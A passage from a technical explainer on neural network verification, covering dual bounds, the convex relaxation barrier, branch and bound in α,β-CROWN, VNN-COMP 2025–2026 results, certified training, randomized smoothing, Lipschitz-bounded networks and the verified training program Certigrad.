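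Other verifiers, such as CORA and PyRAT, use zonotopes, which enclose each undecided node between two parallel lines. For node 2 the upper line has a slope of 0.25, so a zonotope's lower line would have the same slope and reach 0.75 without any search. Parallel lines happen to work well here, but they are not always the best choice.

### The dual method

Dvijotham and colleagues derived similar bounds with a different method. They treat the network's equations as constraints in an optimisation problem, then replace those constraints with a penalty for breaking them.

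In the example, let a and b be the values that enter the two nodes. They should equal x and x − 0.5. The dual method lets x, a and b vary independently within their ranges and maximises

max(0, a) − 2·max(0, b) + μ₁(x − a) + μ₂(x − 0.5 − b).

Any choice of the multipliers μ₁ and μ₂ gives a valid upper bound on s. When a and b have their correct values, both brackets are zero and the expression equals s(x). The combinations include these correct ones, so the maximum over all of them cannot be lower than the true maximum of s.

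Removing the equations also makes the problem easy. It falls apart into three separate problems with one variable each. If both multipliers are 0, the bound is 1, the same as for intervals. If μ₁ = 0.5 and μ₂ = −0.5, the terms in x cancel. What remains is

- max(0, a) − 0.5a, which is at most 0.5,
- −2·max(0, b) + 0.5b, which is at most 0,
- a constant of 0.25.

The total is again 0.75. The two results agree because, as Dvijotham and colleagues proved, their best bound for ReLU networks equals the optimum of a linear program that Ehlers published in 2017. That program restricts each node to the region between such lines.

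For a larger network, the method improves the multipliers step by step, and the user can stop at any time and still have a valid bound. The method also applies to smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, and to input sets that are not simple boxes, such as the set of images in which at most k pixels change, each by at most ε. This set can represent an attacker who can put a small sticker on a sign but can't alter the whole picture.

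The multipliers can come from any source, because even a poor guess gives a valid bound. *Training verified learners with learned verifiers* (2018) uses the dual bound in training and trains a second network to propose the multipliers.

### The limit of treating nodes one at a time

In the example, no choice of slopes or multipliers can bring the bound below 0.75. At x = 0.5, the upper line of node 1 allows an output of 0.75, and the lower lines of node 2 allow an output of 0. The real network cannot produce this combination, because node 1 outputs 0.5 there. But each output is allowed when its node is considered alone, so any method that encloses each node separately in a convex region must allow a score of 0.75.

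Salman, Yang and colleagues studied this limit in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019). They showed that many seemingly different methods, including CROWN and the dual approaches, were versions of one relaxation and could not do better than its optimum. They computed this optimum for a range of image classifiers and found it only slightly better than the bounds from the fast methods. A large gap remained between the robustness the relaxation could prove and the robustness the classifiers showed under attack.

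Researchers have since found ways around the barrier. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) tightens the relaxation of a single node by considering all the values that feed into it, where earlier methods considered only their weighted sum. This would not help in the example, since each node receives only x. α,β-CROWN can add constraints that link several nodes (cutting planes), but it mainly gets past the barrier by splitting cases.

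### Splitting cases

Suppose the verifier splits on node 1, which changes mode at x = 0.

If x is at most 0, node 1 outputs 0. Node 2 receives at most −0.5, so it also outputs 0, and s = 0.

If x is at least 0, node 1 outputs exactly x and needs no upper line. Only node 2 is undecided, and the bound is

s ≤ x − 2α(x − 0.5).

With α = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.5 for every x. The bound is now below 0.6 in both cases, which proves the claim. The true maximum is also 0.5.

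The verifier has to optimise the slope again after the split, because the old slope of 0.25 would still give 0.75 in the second case, and a slope of 0 or 1 would give 1. Each split tightens the remaining bounds, and tighter bounds settle more cases without further splits.

Here the split shortens the range of x. In an image classifier, the condition that a given node is active usually depends on many pixels, so the images that meet it no longer form a box. β-CROWN handles this by adding the condition to the bound with a multiplier β, much as in the dual method.

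To see how, suppose the verifier splits on node 2 and considers the case in which it is active. Then x is at least 0.5, node 1 is active too, and s = 1 − x. If the verifier ignored the condition and maximised over the whole range from −1 to 1, it would get 2. Instead it uses

s ≤ 1 − x + β(x − 0.5), with β ≥ 0.

The added term is never negative where the condition holds, so this remains a valid upper bound for the case. With β = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5 for every x. The verifier has used the condition without computing the shape of the region.

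For a full-sized network, the search repeats a few steps:

1. An attack algorithm looks for a counterexample. If it finds one, the search ends.
2. The verifier bounds the score, and stops if the bound proves the property.
3. Otherwise it picks an undecided node and creates two cases, one for each mode.
4. It bounds the new cases, many at a time on a graphics processor, and splits again any that remain open.

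Once a case has no undecided nodes, the network is linear within it, so the best bound is exact. The method is therefore complete for ReLU networks, apart from rounding errors. Much recent work tries to reduce the number of cases. Kaulen and colleagues describe a 2025 addition to α,β-CROWN that discards parts of a case that cannot contain a counterexample. On one set of controller stability problems, it reduced the problem size and the running time by more than half.

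The 2026 competition gives an idea of how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple uses CROWN and α-CROWN and never splits cases. On 200 robustness properties for the CIFAR-100 image collection, it and α,β-CROWN each found 33 counterexamples, but α,β-CROWN also proved 127 properties, while SuperSimple proved none. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the organisers had removed images that plain CROWN could verify, and SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor. On a benchmark of malware classifiers, where nobody reports such filtering, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN 121.

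### The verification competition

The yearly competition, VNN-COMP, compares verifiers on the same problems and on rented computers of equal cost. The problems are grouped into benchmarks, which are sets of related problems whose time limits normally add up to no more than six hours. In 2025 the regular track had 16 benchmarks, each chosen by at least half of the participants, and an extended track had 9.

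A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing if it runs out of time or returns "unknown". Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if it is right more than 15 times out of 16. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, which gives every benchmark equal weight.

For most problems nobody knows the correct answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. They can therefore penalise a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample.

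Rounding made this harder in 2025. Some counterexamples violated the property on one machine and narrowly satisfied it on another, so Kaulen and colleagues published two sets of results, with and without a tolerance of one millionth. SobolBox, a tool that samples inputs and may report a property as true without proving it, had 55 wrong answers without the tolerance and 437 with it. In 2026 the organisers decided that a counterexample that narrowly fails to violate the property would still earn points but would no longer count as evidence against another tool's proof.

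Ladner and colleagues presented the 2026 results on 24 July. The regular track had grown to 24 benchmarks, so the highest possible score rose from 1,600 to 2,400. The table shows the regular-track results, using the strict rule for 2025.

| Tool | 2025 place and score | 2026 place and score |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1st, 1,566.9 | 1st, 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | did not enter | 2nd, 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 3rd, 1,228.4 | 3rd, 1,813.6 |
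| NeuralSAT | 2nd, 1,430.2 | 4th, 1,725.5 |
| NNV | 5th, 796.4 | 5th, 1,149.5 |
| CORA | 4th, 987.2 | 6th, 1,055.5 |
| nnenum | 6th, 740.3 | 11th, 489.3 |
| SobolBox | 7th, 593.3 | 12th, 450.8 |

Both reports conclude that the most successful tools combine linear bounds, branch and bound, and graphics processors. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular-track problems, about 94%, with one wrong answer. Vibecheck, a new AI-assisted tool, settled 3,108 with no wrong answers. It uses optimised slopes, as α-CROWN does, and several other known techniques, so a small team can now quickly build a leading verifier from published ideas.

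Results vary more for image classifiers. CIFAR-100 contains small pictures, each with one of 100 possible labels, and TinyImageNet has 200. VGG-16 is a well-known network for large photographs. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and compute how strongly each patch should influence the others.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Average time limit in 2026 | α,β-CROWN 2025 | α,β-CROWN 2026 | Vibecheck 2026 |
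|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 64.5% | 80.0% | 79.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 87.5% | 88.5% | 89.0% |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 20 minutes | 100% | 100% | 88.9% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 62.5% | 61.5% | 55.5% |

The percentages are the shares of problems settled, by proof or by counterexample. Some of the rise on CIFAR-100 may come from easier images rather than better verifiers. Both reports list the same version of NeuralSAT's code, yet its share on CIFAR-100 also rose, from 56% to 68.5%. On TinyImageNet, its share fell from 76.5% to 68%.

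In 2025, NNV reported 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 properties as true. This looks better than the results in the table but needs caution, because the organisers counted 19 of these answers as wrong with the small tolerance. NNV also includes a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, but Kaulen and colleagues do not state whether NNV used it here.

In 2026, a tool called ACT reported all 200 properties of the vision transformers as true, while α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. No other tool contradicted ACT, but that is weak evidence for its proofs. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all images for which a strong attack found a counterexample, so most of the properties are probably true, and even an unsound tool could score well. On two other benchmarks, ACT gave ten answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Its result on the vision transformers may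 still be correct.

### Why the number of parameters says little about difficulty

α,β-CROWN settled every VGG-16 problem but fewer than two thirds of those for transformers with about one two-thousandth as many parameters. An even smaller network appears in a 2026 benchmark on the stability of a drone's controller. The organisers list it as having 275 parameters. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved all 68 of its true properties, but PyRAT and NNV, which also tried, proved none.

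One reason is the size of the input set. The VGG-16 properties range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. If only a few pixels change slightly, most nodes keep the same mode and the verifier can treat them exactly, so the difficulty of verification depends more on the number of undecided nodes than on the total number of nodes.

The type of calculation also affects how tight the bounds can be. Splitting a ReLU's input range once, at zero, makes it exactly linear on each part. Transformers also multiply varying quantities by one another and use smooth functions such as the softmax, which turns scores into proportions. Splitting the range of a curved function tightens the linear bounds but never makes them exact.

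Training also has a large effect. Ladner and colleagues report results for six classifiers trained to make proofs easier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10, an image collection with ten labels, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 6.6% of images for one network and 14.3% for a wider version, with changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness scale. For a pair trained for changes of up to 8/255, it ran out of time on 1.3% of images for both networks. Timeouts were therefore less common with the larger changes, and the wider network had more of them in only one of the two pairs.

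The percentages also depend on the choice of problems. The CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks exclude images that simple bounds could handle. The description of the VGG-16 benchmark mentions no such filtering, and its 18 problems have much longer time limits. The table therefore shows only that a verifier can prove some properties of a very large network, not that VGG-16 is easier to verify in general than a small transformer.

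### Is a distance ball the right specification?

Nearly all of these image properties concern a distance ball, the set of all images within ε of a given image. Distance balls are mathematically convenient, but there are good reasons to doubt that they describe what users want.

An engineer could write conditions for ACAS Xu in feet and degrees, but single pixels have no such meaning. A distance ball around one picture of a stop sign leaves out nearly all other pictures of stop signs. It excludes a picture of the same sign taken from one step to the left, because moving the camera changes many pixels by a large amount.

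The ball can also include failures that an expert would not count as errors. For example, CIFAR-100 has separate labels for maple and oak trees. If a slight change to a blurred picture changes the network's answer from "maple" to "oak", the network violates local robustness just as much as if it had answered "bus", even though a botanist might not be able to name the tree in either picture.

However, many counterexamples are clear mistakes by the network. One benchmark for networks that recognise German traffic signs has 45 properties, covering nine images with changes of up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 steps in pixel value. In 2025, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 43 of the 45, so at least seven of the nine properties with changes of a single step were violated. On the usual scale of 256 steps, no driver could see such a change. The networks may already have misread one or two of the original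 images, but that can hardly explain all seven violations.

Engineers can also change which outputs count as correct. A benchmark based on YOLO, a family of networks that locate objects in a picture, requires only that at least one predicted box identify the same object with enough confidence. Similarly, a property for tree pictures could accept either "maple" or "oak".

A more ambitious reply replaces the distance ball with changes that occur in the world. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Illinois designed the MetaRoom benchmark for indoor robots. It uses a detailed three-dimensional scan of a room to compute how the picture changes as the camera moves forward or turns. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the 100 problems, proving the property in 93.

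These movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, and a moving robot exceeds them almost at once. The competition version also simplifies the set of pictures by recording the lowest and highest value of each pixel during the movement and letting all 5,376 values vary independently between those limits. The movement has only one dimension, so the resulting box contains many pictures that no camera position would produce. A proof for the box covers the real movement, but a counterexample may be an impossible picture, which was the original objection.

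Another approach avoids the box by building the change to the image into the network. The team behind Marabou joined a classifier of handwritten digits to a generative network, which takes a digit and a few numbers describing a slant and produces a slanted version. The verifier treats the two networks as one and lets these numbers vary, so it considers only pictures that the generator can produce. Six tools settled all 72 of these problems in 2026, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples.

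The guarantee now depends on the generator, which is itself a learned component. If the generator cannot produce some kinds of slanted handwriting that people write, the proof does not cover them, and only a comparison with real handwriting, not a verifier, can reveal the omission. For a camera, the equivalent assumption is that the scan of the room is accurate. These specifications are closer to what users care about than a distance ball, but they depend more on evidence outside the proof.

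None of these proofs covers images that nobody has examined. To estimate how a network will do on new images, researchers usually verify thousands of test images and report certified accuracy, the share that the network classifies correctly and provably keeps classifying correctly within ε. One of the CIFAR-10 networks above is correct on 83.5% of 10,000 test images and has a certified accuracy of 66.0% for changes of up to 2/255. If new images come from the same source, the network should classify about 66% of them correctly and robustly, with a margin of error of around one percentage point. This estimate does not identify which new images are safe.

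A user could instead run the verifier on each new image as it arrives. A successful run would prove that small changes to the image cannot alter the decision, though not that the decision is right. A hospital could wait 100 seconds for such a proof about a scan, but a car that processes several pictures a second would need a network for which proofs are much faster.

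## Classifiers trained or modified so that robustness can be proved

Engineers can get faster proofs by changing the classifier instead of improving the verifier. They can train it so that simple bounds are enough to prove robustness, add random noise to its inputs and take a majority vote of its predictions, or build it from layers that cannot amplify a change in their input. All three approaches reduce accuracy somewhat.

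### Why ordinary networks resist proof

The usual way to make a classifier robust is adversarial training. At each step, an attack algorithm looks for a small change to the image that raises the loss (the number that training is meant to lower), and the network learns from the changed image. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained such a network on CIFAR-10, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 8/255, about 3% of the brightness scale. The network classified 73.55% of test images correctly without an attack and 41.99% under attack. But the verifier α,β-CROWN could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images, with 1,000 seconds allowed for each.

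Ten images is a small sample, and the attack results suggest that only about four were robust. But the failure is typical. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) also reports that verifiers can prove little about adversarially trained networks.

Adversarial training uses the scores only at individual points, so it doesn't keep the bounds between those points narrow. Suppose a score is 10p − 10q, where the nodes p and q always have the same output, between 1 and 1.2. The true score is always 0, but interval bounds treat the nodes separately and allow anything from −2 to 2. If every input to a weighted sum is uncertain by ±r, the interval for the sum is uncertain by ±r times the total of the absolute weights. If that total is 5 in each layer, five layers can widen the interval by a factor of 3,125. Linear bounds handle such cancellation better, but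 they are still loose when many nodes are undecided.

### Training on worst-case bounds

Certified training puts the bounds into the loss. Let dᵢ be the score of a rival label i minus the score of the correct label. The standard loss for one image is

log(1 + Σ exp(dᵢ)),

where the sum runs over all rival labels. For certified training, the program computes an upper bound Dᵢ on each dᵢ over the whole distance ball, using intervals, and minimises

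log(1 + Σ exp(Dᵢ)).

The loss grows with every dᵢ, so replacing each dᵢ with its upper bound Dᵢ gives a value that is never below the true worst-case loss in the ball. Adversarial training can underestimate that loss, because an attack may miss the most harmful change. If every Dᵢ is negative, the network is provably robust at that image.

Suppose there is one rival label, whose score is 3 below the correct label's on the original image and at least 1 below it everywhere in the ball. An attack finds an image in the ball where the rival is 1.5 below, while the interval bound shows only that the rival is never more than 2 above.

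| Loss computed from | Value of d | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The original image | −3 | 0.05 |
| The attack | −1.5 | 0.20 |
| The true worst case | −1 | 0.31 |
| The interval bound | 2 | 2.13 |

This network is already robust, but the interval loss is still high. Training therefore continues to adjust the weights until the bound improves, mostly by shrinking them and removing cancellation. These changes also make it harder for the network to fit the data. In some early networks trained on worst-case bounds, many weights ended up at exactly zero.

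Gowal and colleagues introduced the interval method in 2018. To keep training stable, they gradually increased ε and moved from the standard loss to the interval loss over hundreds of passes through the data.

### Why looser bounds train better networks

Jovanović and colleagues found that networks trained with loose interval bounds reached higher certified accuracy than networks trained with tighter bounds. They trained the same network with different bounds on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and certified each version with the bounds used to train it. Certified accuracy was 86.8% with intervals, 70.2% with CROWN's linear bounds, and 69.8% with bounds made of two parallel lines. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it was 29.0% with intervals and 22.8% with parallel lines, while training with CROWN ran out of memory.

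Jovanović and colleagues identified two properties of tight bounds that make the gradients used in training misleading. A strictly tighter bound can therefore give worse results, which could not happen with perfect optimisation.

One problem is that the CROWN bound can be discontinuous in the network's parameters. Suppose a ReLU node receives x + w, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is a trainable parameter, and the score is the node's output plus 1. When w is just below 0, CROWN gives the node's lower line a slope of 0, and the lower bound on the score is 1. When w is just above 0, CROWN uses a slope of 1, and the bound is w. The bound therefore drops from 1 to almost 0 as w passes 0, and the gradient before the drop does not reflect it. The interval bound stays at 1.

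The other is sensitivity. The slope of the upper line is a ratio of bounds, and such ratios build up from layer to layer. In a network with two hidden layers of 100 nodes, the final bound can depend on a change in the first layer's weights through a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 60,000, compared with degree 1 for intervals. High-degree functions can have many local optima where training gets stuck.

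To test the first explanation, Jovanović and colleagues loosened interval bounds and then added artificial jumps. In one setting, the loosened bounds gave 73.4% on MNIST without jumps, while a slightly tighter version with a few jumps gave 78.3%. With very many jumps, the result fell to 11.3%, about what a network gets by giving every image the same label. Jumps can therefore ruin training, but the benefit of the extra tightness outweighed the harm from a few of them. It is harder to say how much each property matters for the usual bounds, because changes that improved one property often made another worse. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) builds on the same explanation and smooths the loss so that training can use tighter bounds.

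Most recent methods still use interval bounds in training but reduce their influence. SABR computes them only for a small box around a point found by an attack, and MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the interval loss and the adversarial loss. Neither method gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. This doesn't weaken the final guarantee, because a sound verifier checks the network after training.

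Melis and colleagues' method, AD-CERT, adds a teacher, an adversarially trained network of the same design. The new network learns to give attacked images the same label probabilities that the teacher gives the originals, and an interval loss keeps it easy to verify. On TinyImageNet, they varied the interval loss's share of the total weight between 0.05% and 5%. Lowering that share raised standard accuracy. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then collapsed when the share became too small.

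### CIFAR-10 at 8/255, from 2018 to 2026

Three percentages describe each network. Standard accuracy is the share of unchanged test images that the network classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on the network's true robust accuracy, and certified accuracy is a lower limit. The figures up to 2022 come from *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022), which introduced SortNet, a network whose scores cannot change quickly. Melis and colleagues report the rest.

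| Method | Year | Standard | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAP (training on linear bounds) | 2018 | 28.67% | not reported | 21.78% |
| Interval training | 2018 | 50.99% | 31.27% | 29.19% |
| CROWN-IBP (intervals, with linear bounds for the output) | 2020 | 45.98% | 34.58% | 33.06% |
| Interval training with a shorter warm-up | 2021 | 48.94% | not reported | 34.97% |
| SortNet | 2022 | 54.84% | 41.50% | 40.39% |
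| Interval training, retuned | 2025 | 48.51% | not reported | 35.28% |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 2025 | 54.28% | not reported | 35.41% |
| AD-CERT | 2026 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| AD-CERT's teacher (adversarial training only) | 2026 | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |

The attacks differ, so small differences in the fourth column mean little.

AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy of the ReLU networks here, but it leads retuned interval training by only 0.56 percentage points. In a controlled comparison in the same paper, AD-CERT scores 35.60%. The gain in standard accuracy is larger, about five percentage points.

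Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, also found that progress at this distance has stalled. They argue that comparing one network per method is misleading, because every method can trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy. They searched automatically for the best trade-offs four methods could achieve. At 8/255, each method produced some of the best trade-offs overall, and the two older methods did best when standard accuracy mattered more.

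Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos also found that published figures are too high. Researchers commonly choose training settings by their results on the test images, which favours settings that happen to suit those images. When the three chose settings using separate images, every method did worse on the test images. Even the modest gains in the table may therefore come partly from tuning to the test images.

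AD-CERT's true robust accuracy lies between 35.84% and 36.69%, while the teacher's could be anywhere from near zero to 41.99%. If the teacher's is close to the upper limit, certified training has produced a less robust network whose robustness is easier to prove. Some users would still prefer the AD-CERT network, since researchers have broken many defences that had withstood earlier attacks. But it misclassifies nearly half of all unchanged images, compared with about a quarter for the teacher.

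### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, however large. Most later work builds on the version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). The method builds a smoothed classifier g from a classifier f. Given an image, g returns the label that f is most likely to give to a copy with random noise added to every pixel value. The noise is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

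The guarantee uses Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Suppose f gives label A to a noisy copy of x with probability p, and an attacker moves x by a distance r in some direction.

1. The proof assumes nothing about f except p, so it must allow for the worst arrangement of labels.
2. Moving the image makes the noisy copies furthest along the direction of movement more common. The worst f therefore gives label A to every copy up to some threshold t in that direction, and another label to every copy beyond it.
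3. Noise in any one direction is normal with standard deviation σ, so Φ(t/σ) = p, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Hence t = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).
4. After the move, the noise is centred at r, and the probability of label A is Φ((t − r)/σ).
5. This probability is above one half whenever r < t.

The smoothed classifier therefore keeps its label for every change smaller than

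R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. A change of size 1 could reduce the share of label A from 99% to 63%, which is still a majority. A change of size 1.3 could reduce it to 39%. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from p alone.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the certification program estimates it. It classifies 100 noisy copies of the input to choose the likely majority label, then 100,000 new copies to count how often that label appears. It calculates a lower confidence bound on p from the count and uses this bound in the formula. For the bound to reach 0.99, about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies must receive the chosen label. If the bound is not above one half, the program gives no certificate.

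The guarantee is therefore statistical. Cohen and colleagues allowed an error probability of at most 0.1% for each image, so on average up to ten certificates in 10,000 images could be wrong. The limited sample also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on p is about 0.99993 and R is about 3.8σ.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson argue in *LipNeXt* (2026) that this error rate makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that lowering it takes many more copies. The claim about copies seems overstated. When all the copies agree, reducing the allowed error from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the maximum radius only from about 3.8σ to 3.6σ, and doubling the number of copies would restore the original radius. But no finite sample reduces the error probability to zero.

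The guarantee also covers only g, not f. A tiny change may still alter the label f gives the image, so anyone who certifies g but deploys f has no guarantee. Because g is defined by a probability, it can't be run exactly, so a program classifies a limited number of noisy copies and abstains when the vote is too close. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, Cohen and colleagues' program abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can make the vote close, which makes the program abstain more often.

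Their ImageNet results, from a sample of 500 images, show how accuracy falls as the radius grows:

| Radius | Best σ | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 57% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 57% | 19% |
| 3 | 1 | 44% | 12% |

More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture. Many later systems therefore remove noise from each copy before classifying it, often with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images. The formula still holds because the denoiser and the classifier together count as f. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to be robust to the denoiser's errors and reports better certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) lets σ vary between images. According to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*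 (2025), however, smoothing can still certify only against small attacks and lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

A function has Lipschitz constant K if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. Let m be the lead of the top label over the runner-up, and suppose that no lead between two labels can change faster than K times the distance. An attacker then has to move the image by at least

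m/K

to change the label. With a lead of 0.6 and K = 1, the certified radius is 0.6. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain in their tutorial, such a certificate takes only a single run of the network.

Finding a small K is difficult. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid bound, but in an ordinary network it is usually far too large. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give 1,024, even if no input is amplified that much. Designers therefore use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, so each layer's constant is 1.

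Keeping matrices orthogonal during training takes a lot of computation, which long limited the size of such networks. LipNeXt updates each matrix by multiplying it by another that is almost exactly orthogonal, and corrects the accumulated error after each pass through the data. It combines information from neighbouring parts of the image by shifting some values one position sideways, up or down, which also preserves length. It replaces the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, with a function that takes the absolute value of three quarters of the entries and leaves the rest unchanged.

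With these changes, Hu and colleagues trained networks with up to two billion parameters. On ImageNet, the largest had a standard accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a Euclidean radius of 36/255. A version trained for radius 1 had a standard accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4% at that radius, where the best earlier Lipschitz network in their comparison had reached 14.2%. At 36/255, however, an earlier network with 86 million parameters had reached a certified accuracy of 40.7%, using artificially generated training images that LipNeXt did not use here.

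The certificate assumes that the final matrices are exactly orthogonal. Computers store them with rounding errors, so the gap between exact and rounded arithmetic affects this method as well.

The usual Lipschitz designs work badly when perturbations are measured by the largest change to any single pixel value, as in the 8/255 example. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* proves that networks made only of weighted sums and one-input activation functions, with each layer's Lipschitz constant limited to 1, cannot closely approximate even simple functions such as the kth largest of their inputs. Each node in SortNet therefore sorts its inputs, then takes a weighted sum of the sorted values, with absolute weights that add up to at most 1. Sorting keeps the constant at 1 because if no input changes by more than ε, neither does the kth largest.

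SortNet's 40.39% from 2022 is still the highest certified accuracy at 8/255 in Melis and colleagues' comparison, and its standard accuracy is slightly above AD-CERT's. For smaller changes, AD-CERT certifies more images. It certifies 65.08% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, compared with 56.94% for SortNet, and 28.19% of TinyImageNet images at 1/255, compared with 18.18%.

### Comparing the three routes

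Radii of 36/255 and 8/255 are not directly comparable here, because the first is a Euclidean distance for the whole image and the second applies to each value separately. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Changing all of them by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1.74, while a Euclidean radius of 36/255 allows a change of only 0.65/255 if it is spread evenly over all the values. LipNeXt certifies 73.2% of CIFAR-10 images at 36/255, a much weaker requirement than the one in the 8/255 table.

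| | Certified training and a verifier | Randomized smoothing | Lipschitz-bounded network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Certain, for the trained network | Holds with a chosen probability, for the smoothed classifier | Certain, for the trained network |
| Usual distance | Largest change to any value | Euclidean | Euclidean, or largest change for SortNet |
| Standard and certified accuracy | 53.69% and 35.84% (CIFAR-10, 8/255) | 57% and 37% (ImageNet, radius 1) | 41.0% and 22.4% (ImageNet, radius 1); 54.84% and 40.39% (CIFAR-10, 8/255) |
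| Cost per image | Under a millisecond with intervals, up to a limit of 1,000 seconds with α,β-CROWN | 110 seconds for ImageNet in 2019 | One run of the network |

"Certain" here leaves aside rounding errors and bugs in the software.

The most direct comparison is on ImageNet at radius 1, where Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier from 2019 has a certified accuracy about 15 percentage points higher than that of LipNeXt from 2026, though LipNeXt is a far larger network. However, LipNeXt's guarantee is deterministic and needs one run of the network instead of about 100,000. Smoothing is less promising when perturbations are measured by the largest change to any value, because its guarantees get weaker as the number of pixels grows.

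The computing time needed for certified training depends on how many difficult images the user wants to settle. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos spent 1,311 hours verifying the MTL-IBP networks they had selected for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds reduced the total to 208 hours and left the best trade-offs unchanged. They recommend that researchers aim for networks that are quick to verify, rather than use longer time limits to gain a few more proofs.

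Interval bounds and Lipschitz certificates are both fast enough for a camera in a moving car. SortNet's program certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set in eight seconds on one graphics card, less than a millisecond per image. But SortNet misclassifies 45% of those images even without an attack, and the certificate does not show which ones.

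## Training software and verification tools: proving that the code is right

The program that trains a network and the verifier that proves properties of it may both contain mistakes. A mistake in the training program can produce a worse network, but a verifier can still check that network. A mistake in the verifier is more dangerous, because the verifier may then report a false property as proved.

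### Certigrad: a proof about the training program

Selsam and colleagues wrote their training program, Certigrad, in a proof assistant called Lean. A developer can use Lean to write a program, state theorems about it and prove them. A small separate program then checks every step of the finished proof, so people can rely on the proof without understanding it.

They explain the method with the softplus function, log(1 + eˣ). Suppose a programmer needs its derivative and mistakenly writes 1/(1 + eˣ). When the programmer tries to prove this correct, Lean reduces the claim to

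1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ).

The two sides agree only at x = 0, so the proof fails, although a test at x = 0 would have passed. The right-hand side is the correct derivative, so the programmer can see from it how to repair the code.

Certigrad trains models that make random choices as they run. The aim is to lower the expected cost, which is the average over all those choices. Computing this average exactly is usually impractical, so the program draws a random sample and estimates the gradient (the direction and rate of steepest increase) from it. The main theorem states that these estimates are unbiased. For every model that meets certain conditions and every parameter value θ,

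average of the estimated gradient = gradient of the expected cost.

For example, suppose a model adds standard normal noise e to θ, and its cost is (θ + e)². The expected cost is θ² + 1, so its gradient is 2θ. The program can estimate this gradient from one sample of e by computing 2(θ + e). At θ = 1, the estimate is 3 if e is 0.5 and 1 if e is −0.5, but the average over all the noise is 2, the true gradient. The theorem does not limit how far single estimates scatter around that average, and training can be slow when they scatter widely.

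The conditions are mostly technical. For example, each node in the model needs a unique name, and the relevant gradients and integrals must exist. Selsam and colleagues discovered several conditions only when they could not complete a proof without them. They also wrote a program that tries to prove the conditions for a particular model, and it succeeded for the model they trained.

They started the proof with a placeholder that always returned zero, and used the failed steps to work out what the code had to do. Once they had a simple correct version, they wrote a faster one that stores intermediate results. Proving the two equivalent exposed two errors in the faster version.

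To measure speed, Certigrad's developers trained a variational autoencoder, a model that learns to compress images and recreate them, on handwritten digits in both Certigrad and TensorFlow, a widely used machine learning library. Each program used two processor cores. The training error fell at the same rate in both, and Certigrad took 7% longer per pass through the data. The proof adds nothing to the running time because Lean checks it once, during development. Most of the computation in training is matrix multiplication, for which Certigrad uses an optimised library called Eigen.

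### What remains to be trusted

The trusted computing base of a verified system is everything that the proof does not cover but that has to be correct for the guarantee to hold. Certigrad's includes the following:

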